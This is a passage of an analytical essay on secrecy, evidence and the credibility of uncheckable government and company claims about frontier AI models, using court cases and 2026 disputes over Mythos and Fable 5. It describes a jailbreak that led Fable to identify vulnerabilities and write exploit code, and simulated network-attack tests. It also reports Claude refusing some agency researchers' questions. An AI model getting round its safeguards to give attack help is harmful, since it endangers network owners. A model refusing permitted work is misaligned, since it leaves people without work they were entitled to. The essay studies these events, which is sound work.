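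The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the other side badly needs the evidence, the judge should examine the claim more closely, but no amount of need can overcome a valid claim. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge shouldn't insist on reading the document, even in private. The justices upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the accident report. The widows later settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

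Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found a declassified copy of the accident report through the internet in 2000. It contained the evidence of negligence that the widows had been looking for. Investigators had found that an engine caught fire and that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields required by its own technical orders, and they considered the plane unsafe to fly. The report gave no details of how the secret equipment worked.

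The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but in 2005 an appeals court refused, reasoning that Air Force officials in the early Cold War could honestly have believed that details of the bomber and its mission were sensitive. So *Reynolds* does not prove that the officials lied. But the Supreme Court accepted the government's secrecy claim over a document that contained little worth protecting, and nobody outside the government could show this for nearly half a century.

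Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose hackers use a frontier model to break into a water company's control system, and the company sues the developer. The water company asks for the NSA's score to show that the developer had been told how dangerous the model was. If the government claimed the privilege, the judge would almost certainly exclude the score. The water company could still use the developer's own tests and emails, and might win with them. But if the developer couldn't defend itself properly without the secret evidence, the judge might dismiss the whole case.

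### Secret filings and the TikTok case

When the government claims the state secrets privilege, neither side can use the evidence. In some cases the government tries instead to use classified evidence that only the judge sees. The other side can't point out mistakes in it and may not know what it is about. In criminal cases a 1980 law, the Classified Information Procedures Act, gives defendants some protection. Prosecutors may offer an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, and the judge can throw out the charges if the substitution would make the trial unfair. No equivalent law covers ordinary civil suits.

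Congress and the government both relied on secret evidence about TikTok. On 7 March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a classified session on the app, and the same day it voted 50 to 0 for a bill to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The unanimous vote made the evidence seem overwhelming. But Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, attended a different classified briefing a few days later and said that nothing she heard was unique to TikTok. She voted against the bill. Voters could not tell whether she had missed something or the committee had been too easily persuaded.

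The bill became law in April 2024, and TikTok challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read, along with heavily redacted versions for them and the public. TikTok objected and proposed that the court appoint a special master to examine the material.

The court upheld the law in December 2024 and said it had relied only on the public evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) and also left the classified evidence out of its analysis. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad it had, because secret evidence in a court case raises obvious constitutional concerns.

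The public evidence was enough because the courts did not require proof that China had already misused the app. The D.C. Circuit noted that the government had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The judges deferred to the government's predictions and thought Congress could act on the risk, given how much data the app collected and how much control China has over its companies.

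This was fairer to TikTok than a ruling based on evidence it could not see, but it also meant that no court said publicly whether the briefing before the 50 to 0 vote was accurate. Trump began delaying enforcement of the law on his first day back in office, so he does not seem to have considered the danger urgent, though he had other reasons to keep a popular app running.

A court could likewise uphold a restriction on a frontier model because everyone accepts that such models can find software vulnerabilities, without ever looking at the NSA score that had alarmed Congress.

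### Anthropic's suits over its designation as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department gave courts a chance to examine a national security claim about an AI model in more detail. The company would not let the government use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court.

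Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined in April to block the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the department obtained AI during a war.

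By summer the department had to produce the records behind its decision. "The record is slim," Lin wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found in August that the designation did not meet the terms of the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She permanently enjoined the designation.

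On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. The two courts had the same basic facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, but the statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. The statute in the California case referred to the risk that an "adversary" would compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case referred to "any person," which the majority took to include an American company with no hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the Washington statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

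The majority's treatment of the technical evidence matters more for AI testing. Steptoe reports that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour. They noted that Claude had declined to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said its terms of use ruled out an operation the department might carry out. They concluded that the department could reasonably worry about Claude refusing to cooperate during an operation.

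A sceptical engineer would want to know how often Claude refused, what the researchers had asked it, and whether the problem persisted. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges still took them into account. They also held that the department had not followed procedures the law required before a designation, but that this error was harmless.

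The litigation did test one technical claim. The government had said that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after the department had deployed it, but abandoned this claim during the case. Anthropic could contest the claim effectively because it had built the model and knew how its updates worked. The majority still ruled for the government, because it thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

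On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a prediction on. At that point, both the California injunction and the designation that the D.C. Circuit had upheld were still in force.

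### Whether a judge can tell if a secret result is right

Secrecy law seldom requires a judge to ask whether secret information is true. In a FOIA case the judge decides whether an exemption covers the record, and in a state secrets case whether disclosure would be dangerous. A badly designed test can produce a wrong score that is still properly classified, for example because releasing it would reveal which government network the testers used. A judge who upheld the classification would have no reason to look for the mistake.

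Courts get closer to the question when the government uses a finding to justify an action against someone, as it did with Anthropic. The judge can then ask whether officials followed the required procedure, whether they had any evidence, and whether they had another motive. Judge Lin asked all three questions and ruled against the government. But the D.C. Circuit needed only a reasonable concern, and neither court had to work out how likely Claude was to fail in an operation.

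Lack of expertise doesn't fully explain this caution. Judges regularly decide technical disputes in patent cases with help from experts hired by both sides. They could handle many questions about an AI benchmark the same way, such as whether the testers had run it often enough or whether the scoring rule made sense. But in a secret case, they usually lack an opponent who has read the evidence and can explain what is wrong with it. A judge could ask for an independent expert, but the expert would need access to classified information, and the executive branch would normally decide whether to grant it.

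## Why a claim that cannot be checked is weak evidence

A judge can often decide a case without finding out whether a secret test result is correct. But a voter or legislator deciding whether to support an AI bill may need to form an opinion on whether the result is correct, relying only on what officials and companies say about it. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how likely those officials and companies would be to say the same thing if it were false.

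### How far a claim should change a reader's mind

The usual measure of a claim's strength as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false. A claim with a ratio of one gives the listener no information about whether it is true. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes intelligence analysts who estimated this ratio for each new item of evidence while a computer kept track of the odds.

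Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks. An official then tells her that it can, but says the evidence is secret. She guesses that he would say this 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. In 100 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 30, and he would make it in 27 of them. It would be false in 70, and he would make it in 42 of them. She would hear the claim 69 times in all, and it would be true 27 times, so her belief should rise to about 39 per cent:

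(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.39

Now suppose the official knows that independent engineers will examine his evidence and correct him in public if he is wrong. Fear of exposure cuts the chance that he makes the claim when it is false from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. He would still make it in 27 of the 30 cases where it is true, but in only 7 of the 70 where it is false, so her belief should rise to about 79 per cent, even though his words are the same and she hasn't seen the evidence in either case.

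The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how often officials make false claims about AI, partly because of secrecy. The 60 per cent could also reflect honest mistakes rather than lies. The official may have misunderstood a test, repeated a colleague's loose wording, or relied on a benchmark that gives alarming scores to harmless models. The prospect of outside scrutiny would reduce these mistakes too, because he would probably read the test report more carefully before speaking.

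A reader who already thought the claim 80 per cent likely would raise her estimate to about 86 per cent after hearing the uncheckable version. She might feel that the official had proved the point, even though her estimate had barely changed.

### When silence counts against a speaker

The reader could also infer something from what the official leaves out. An official who had convincing evidence would probably publish it, so its absence suggests that he has none. Economists showed in 1981 that this inference can be very strong under certain conditions.

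Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of zero to 100 apples. The seller can't get away with lying, because buyers can count the apples later, but he may say nothing or say something vague and true. Buyers assume an unlabeled box is empty, since a seller with three apples would gain by saying there were at least three. If he says "at least six", they assume there are exactly six, because if he had seven he would have said so. He therefore does best by stating the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, provided the buyer can detect any withholding.

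For this to work, buyers must know that the seller has the information, the seller must be able to release it at little or no cost, and buyers must be able to verify it. Grossman noted that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world could not be verified, because "best" isn't detailed enough. Senator Warner's statement that Mythos "broke into" classified systems is also not detailed enough to verify.

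Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, a manager with evidence can pretend to have none, because a manager who really has none can't prove it. Investors who punished silence would therefore also punish some managers who had no information to disclose.

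Classification gives officials a different innocent reason for staying silent. The public may know that the NSA has test scores, but an official has to keep them secret whether they are convincing or weak. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the secret evidence is strong. She expects an official who is free to publish to release strong evidence 80 per cent of the time and weak evidence 10 per cent of the time. If he publishes nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent. If secrecy rules mean that strong evidence comes out only 5 per cent of the time and weak evidence never does, she should lower it only to about 29 per cent.

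Some speakers have a better excuse than others for withholding evidence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper about companies, shows that the losses from disclosure justify silence only if they outweigh the benefits. They clearly do for an NSA analyst, who could go to prison. Presidents and companies can release their own secrets much more freely, so a reader can reasonably hold their silence against them more than the analyst's. But even a president would have good reason not to publish a list of the networks that a model had got into.

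### Three alarming results out of ten

Officials can also release only part of the evidence. Suppose an agency runs ten tests on a model, gets alarming results in three, and discloses only those three. Every published result is accurate, but the reader may still be badly misinformed.

To see how badly, assume that a dangerous model produces an alarming result in half of all tests and an ordinary model in 30 per cent. The tests are independent of each other, and the reader starts with a 30 per cent belief that the model is dangerous. What she should conclude from the three results depends on what she knows about the rest:

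| What the reader knows | Her belief that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Three alarming results, which she takes for the complete set | 66 per cent |
| All ten results, three of them alarming | 16 per cent |
| Three alarming results, chosen from ten tests | 40 per cent |
| Three alarming results, chosen from thirty tests | 30 per cent |

In the last two rows, the agency releases three alarming results whenever it has at least three, and the reader learns nothing about the other tests. With thirty tests, even an ordinary model would almost always produce three alarming results, so the disclosure should not change her belief. These percentages would not be reliable in an actual case, because real tests of one model are rarely independent and some alarming results are much more serious than others. Still, the example shows that selected results can make a model look dangerous even when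 the full record points towards safety.

Milgrom analysed a similar situation, in which a buyer has time to consider only some of a salesman's data. The salesman reports his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item he reported. She can protect herself this way because she knows how many items he has. Milgrom mentioned that one could also model that number as uncertain, but did not pursue the idea.

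Outsiders know roughly how many evaluations CAISI had run by May 2026, so they can tell that they have seen only a few. The administration has not published a count for the classified benchmarking process. If an official announces three alarming results from it, those could be everything the agencies found or a tiny part of it. An agency that wanted to reassure people could likewise publish only the reassuring results.

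### What officials and companies stand to gain

Officials can gain money, authority and freedom of action from an alarming claim. An agency that defends against a growing threat can ask for a larger budget. If several departments want to lead on AI testing, the one with the most frightening secret results has a good argument for getting the job. An administration that wants to restrict a company's model would benefit from being able to cite a danger without producing the evidence.

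Officials also tend to fear giving too little warning more than giving too much. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called this the "Pearl Harbor Syndrome" when discussing J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director who saw Communists everywhere by the mid-1940s. Moynihan wrote in *Chairman's Foreword* that Hoover wanted to be sure nobody could ever accuse his bureau of failing to warn the President in time. An official who warns of an AI attack that never comes may look overcautious, but one who fails to warn of a real one could lose her job.

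Alarming claims about a model may bring a company customers and investors, because a model that can find flaws in military software sounds as if it would also be good at ordinary programming. The company may also want the claims to lead to rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Holding a model back can give the company a reputation for caution. But alarming claims can also hurt the company, since they may encourage governments to impose export controls on its products.

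Governments and AI companies may also have reasons to understate risks. An official responsible for a network won't want to say how easily a model broke into it, and an administration that has promised not to slow the industry may prefer reassuring results. A company about to launch a product has to think about regulators and lawsuits. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments hesitate to reveal where they use AI in diplomacy and security, while the companies supplying it have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose its failures. Their argument is about withholding information, so it doesn't show that either side exaggerates.

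A speaker can have these incentives and still be sincere. Many people join an agency or company because they already worry about AI. Junior staff may send their superiors the surprising results and leave out the dull ones, so an honest official can pass on a distorted account.

A claim that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. If a company would report a dangerous flaw in its product 40 per cent of the time when the flaw existed and 5 per cent of the time when it didn't, its report should raise a reader's belief that the flaw exists from 30 per cent to about 77 per cent, nearly as far as the official's checkable claim did. But it is hard to tell whether a claim goes against a company's interests. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release gives up sales but also gets a lot of publicity.

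### The Moynihan Commission

Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Moynihan, to study the whole secrecy system. Its 1997 *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. The government has to publish ordinary regulations because they restrict what people do, so a factory owner can read an emissions rule, complain about it and challenge it in court. But people usually can't find out what secrecy keeps from them. If they don't know that an agency tested an AI model, for example, they have no reason to ask for the score.

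Moynihan compared the government to a sluggish market in which organisations keep their secrets until they can trade them for something, such as another agency's secret. He thought officials often gained power by withholding information, even from other parts of the government. The commission found that officials almost routinely leaked classified information to help their side of a policy dispute, which gave "a huge advantage to the least scrupulous players."

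Officials may also classify information that has little to do with security. Senator John Kerry had worked on a committee that reviewed thousands of classified documents about prisoners of war and missing soldiers. Moynihan quoted him as saying that no more than a couple of hundred pages still needed to be classified, and that the documents were usually classified to hide "negative political information, not secrets."

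Secrecy can make information seem more valuable than it is. Moynihan suspected that officials had ignored a 1960 opinion poll showing strong support for Fidel Castro in Cuba partly because anyone could read it. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found some support for this idea in experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments and argues that remarks by unnamed officials can increase public support for military force by leading people to infer that a policy is succeeding. Neither work was about AI, but if people react to AI claims in the same way, they will give the most credit to evidence that nobody can check for them.

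The commission wanted a law to govern classification and require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. Its congressional members introduced the Government Secrecy Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*. Twenty years after the report, a witness told Congress in testimony published by Unredacted that most of the recommendations had never been carried out.

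The commission said that some secrets save lives, and its vice chairman, Larry Combest, stressed in the *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that the country has a moral obligation to protect its informants. An official may therefore be right to keep the evidence for a claim secret, but a good reason for secrecy doesn't make the claim stronger for someone who can't see the evidence.

### Reasons to believe an unchecked claim anyway

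Concern for their reputations discourages officials and companies from making false claims only if people eventually discover that the claims were false. Grossman assumed that his seller would never deal with the same buyers again, because this gave the seller the greatest incentive to mislead them. A general who expects to brief the same senators every few months has more to lose from a false claim. But by the time a classified result becomes public, the official will probably have left and the model will be obsolete.

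Speakers can risk their reputations sooner by predicting something that the public will be able to see. In Grossman's example, a car seller can't easily prove that a car is well built, because its construction is hard to inspect, but he can offer a warranty against breakdowns. An official who can't publish a score could likewise predict that criminals will be able to carry out a certain kind of attack with publicly available models within a year. If the prediction is wrong, people will know to trust her less next time.

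Cleared overseers can also catch falsehoods. If the risk of being caught by a congressional committee reduced the 60 per cent in the first example to 30 per cent, the reader's belief would rise to about 56 per cent instead of 39. Officials may also be more honest with a committee than with the public. War on the Rocks' *The Blessings of Secrecy* argues that advisers are more likely to tell powerful people the truth if they can do so quietly.

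But the overseers have to understand what they are reading. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight depends on being able to evaluate a system independently, and that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable. Rost presents his findings as hypotheses because they rest on his own ratings of six cases. Committee members also usually can't discuss a classified test in public, so their silence doesn't show that they agree with the official.

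Agreement between insiders with opposed interests is better evidence. Suppose a rival company that would prefer to play down the danger says the official is right. The reader thinks it would do this 50 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent if it were false. Together, the two statements should raise her belief from 30 per cent to about 76 per cent. This holds only if the company reached its view independently. If it is repeating what the NSA told it, or both rely on the same flawed benchmark, she has in effect heard only one claim. The two insiders' interests must also differ on this question. Two AI companies may compete for customers and still both benefit if investors think frontier models are extraordinarily powerful.

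A claim that is hard to check can still be true. The official's uncheckable statement was weak evidence, but it justified a higher estimate of the probability of danger. A bank that thought there was a 39 per cent chance of a serious new threat should update its software, because doing so is cheap and useful anyway. A legislator should want stronger evidence before voting for a law that would be expensive and difficult to repeal.

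Secrecy can also keep people from taking a real danger seriously. According to the Center for American Progress' *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy*, the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks believed public opinion might have been different if people had known about the growing threat from al-Qaeda. An honest official with an urgent warning about AI could face the same problem, because people who have learned to discount secret evidence will discount hers too.

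## Claims made in 2026, compared with the public evidence

An official's claim is weak evidence when nobody can check it, but outsiders can often compare it with other evidence, such as a published test of the same model or another insider's account. They can do this for Senator Warner's statement that Mythos broke into classified systems, the Commerce Department's reason for restricting two Anthropic models, and OpenAI's description of the government's review of its model Astra.

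A claim is supported if evidence from people independent of the speaker backs it as stated, and partly supported if that evidence backs only a weaker version. It is unresolved if the public evidence would look much the same whether the claim were true or false.

### Warner's statement about Mythos

Warner said on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He was repeating General Rudd, who was presumably summarising what the testers had told him. If Warner was recalling Rudd's briefing in May, the testers probably used an older version than Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two days before Warner spoke.

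An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The official also said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Mythos to make important software more secure.

A vulnerability may be protected by another defence, or be usable only by someone who already has a password. But the official did not say that Mythos had failed to break in. If Mythos found the flaws in three hours and used them two days later, the official would be right and Warner would be wrong only about the timing. If Mythos never used them, Warner would also be wrong about the break-in.

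Both accounts come from interested parties. Warner wanted closer oversight of frontier models, and a frightening result helps that argument. An official whose colleagues run the tested networks would probably prefer the milder version. But Warner put his name to his statement and named Rudd as his source, so Rudd could have contradicted him.

The claim also changed as news outlets repeated it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* described Mythos as penetrating nearly every classified system the testers tried it on, which is potentially a much smaller claim than Warner's. If the agencies had picked ten systems and Mythos got into nine, this version would be accurate and Warner's would be badly misleading. NDTV Profit's *Mythos Jitters* limited the claim to the NSA's own systems and attributed it directly to Rudd, at a briefing on 11 June.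 All these stories seem to retell a single conversation between Rudd and Warner, though someone who read them all might think that several sources had confirmed the break-in.

Outsiders can infer very little from the NSA's refusal to comment, because the agency would probably refuse to discuss security flaws in classified networks whether Warner was right or wrong. A simple denial would also raise questions about what Mythos had managed to do.

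The best public evidence comes from UK AISI, which doesn't answer to the White House or sell AI models. It tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step network attack and reported the failures as well as the successes. In April the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

These results make a real break-in more believable. A model that could only find flaws could not complete a 32-step attack, because it has to exploit those flaws to continue. Mythos can therefore do more than the unnamed official was willing to confirm, at least some of the time and in a simulation.

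UK AISI's results can't confirm what happened on the American networks. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a lot depends on whether the testers gave Mythos a way in. It also matters whether anyone was watching for intruders and could remove the model. UK AISI's test provides no evidence on either question.

It might seem that a model which failed seven attempts out of ten in April could not have got into almost every system it tried. That depends on how the testers counted. If a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the testers give it five independent attempts at each system, it will get into about 83 per cent of them at least once:

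1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

An agency could reasonably count that way, because a real attacker can also try again. But "broke into almost all" would then describe the best of several attempts, and nobody has said publicly which counting rule the agencies used.

The improvement between April and May is also less certain than it looks. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, luck alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead about 18 per cent of the time.

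There is plenty of other evidence that Mythos can find flaws in ordinary software. InfoQ (2026) reported that it had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. This fits the official's account well, but finding issues in a program falls far short of breaking into a government agency.

Warner's statement therefore has parts of very different strength:

| Part of the claim | Public evidence | Judgment |
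|---|---|---|
| Mythos found weaknesses in secure government systems | The unnamed official agrees, and Mythos has found many flaws elsewhere | Supported |
| It did so within hours | The unnamed official agrees | Supported, though only by an anonymous source |
| It broke in | The official doesn't confirm it; the British simulation makes it plausible | Unresolved |
| It got into almost all classified systems | No published count of the systems tested or entered | Unresolved |

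Overall, the public evidence partly supports the statement. The agencies could settle much of the rest by publishing a few numbers, such as how many systems they tested and how many attempts Mythos had at each. Outsiders also don't know whether the agencies have since fixed the flaws, which probably matters most to anyone whose records are on those systems.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

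The Commerce Department restricted Mythos the day after Warner spoke, so some news reports combined the two stories. No public evidence connects the order to the agencies' tests. The concern that emerged involved a different product, Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against cyber misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of vetted partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick that required it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees in its own offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone.

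Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said that the officials had described it only verbally. According to Just Security, the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. Bloomberg printed the letter, so the public could read it from 16 June.

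The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce sends to a single company in confidence. Nothing suggests that officials had classified it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that a US official confirmed the order existed. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so that Fable could return. Neither statement gave outsiders enough information to judge how serious the issue was.

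#### The bypass that Amazon found

More of the evidence came out when the dispute ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem, though it also builds its own models.

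In its first statement, Anthropic described the technique as finding a few minor, already known flaws and did not mention the exploit code. The omission does not make the statement false, but a reader who relied on it would have thought the jailbreak less serious than it was.

Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do what Fable had done. It gave them the same tasks and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, an attacker would have gained nothing from the jailbreak that he couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

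This argument is strong for the examples in Amazon's report but weaker for the jailbreak itself. A technique that gets past Fable's filters for an easy task might also work for a harder one that weaker models can't do. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful tasks. To check this, an outsider would need to get Amazon's prompts and try them on new targets.

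Officials also had to decide before all this testing was finished. Researchers had found the weakness within three days of the launch, and if it had turned out to be serious, restoring the safeguards later would not have undone any attacks in the meantime. That could justify a short pause, but an 18-day restriction is harder to justify if other models could do the same things.

#### The letter from security specialists

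More than 100 security specialists, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks." They also warned that the order took good defensive tools away from Americans while their adversaries were advancing quickly.

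Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that the letter named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and China that could reproduce what Fable had done. The letter is useful support for Anthropic because the specialists signed it publicly and their colleagues could contradict them. Some of them wanted to use Fable again, but that interest differs from Anthropic's interest in selling it.

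The phrase "not uniquely good" goes further than Anthropic's own position, which is that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and almost all human experts. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that only the Mythos versions could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could simply give Fable the core of the Linux operating system and tell it to find every security bug.

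There is therefore fairly good evidence that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers little help, but much weaker evidence that Mythos itself is ordinary. Anyone who quotes the letter against Warner should distinguish between these two claims. A company has an obvious motive to say its product is the best, but UK AISI's tests suggest that Mythos is at least very capable.

#### The legal basis

The order relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

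The regulation fits the order poorly. It concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered people from every country, including Britain and Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Fable users receive answers to their questions, but not the model's weights. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think Commerce lacks that power now.

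Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the reply unconvincing because the export rules already address a similar case. Showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

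Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. The danger could be real even if the order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, though it called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

#### How the restriction ended

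Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests, such as ordinary debugging, more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the restriction. CAISI has published nothing that would let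 outsiders check Anthropic's account.

The filter may not have been the only reason for lifting the order. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with official testers and a large amount of computing power. Lutnick said in September that the administration now trusted the company, telling Axios, "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). He could have meant the filter, the other promises or both.

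The government had an opportunity to object before the launch. Anthropic said that American officials, UK AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report that authorities raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans. Officials may still have honestly changed their minds, because Amazon's findings were new.

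The order also made the dispute harder for outsiders to check, because UK AISI, the institute best placed to publish an independent opinion, could not test the new models for a time. According to IBTimes UK, the order blocked the institute's access to them, although allied governments kept the older Mythos Preview.

Public evidence partly supports the claim that Fable had a safety problem. Anthropic admitted that the jailbreak existed and changed its product to block it. Whether the jailbreak endangered national security is unresolved, although the public evidence suggests it didn't. Officials may have had classified reasons for the restriction, perhaps from the tests that Warner described. But they lifted it after Anthropic fixed a narrow jailbreak and promised to cooperate in the future, which they seem less likely to have done if they knew of a much larger secret danger.

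### OpenAI's account of the Astra review

Companies can also use a secret review to reassure people, as Altman did in early September when he called the administration's review of GPT-6 Astra "productive". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he stressed the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

He had used almost the same words two months before, in July, when he called the review of GPT-5.6 "a very productive process", according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. He may have been pleased with both reviews, or he may say this about reviews in general, and readers can't tell which from the phrase.

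His July account was more informative in other ways. He said that when government testers found something, OpenAI would either fix it or argue that it was good behaviour, and that the company made "many changes" as a result. Fortune (2026) noted that he did not detail the changes, so they could have been anything from a slightly different refusal message to the removal of a dangerous ability.

OpenAI had good reason to praise the officials involved. In June, at the government's request, it had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and Altman told his staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. After OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him not to proceed until more agencies had agreed. A chief executive who expects to need these officials' goodwill for his next model would probably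 call the process productive even if it had been slow and confused.

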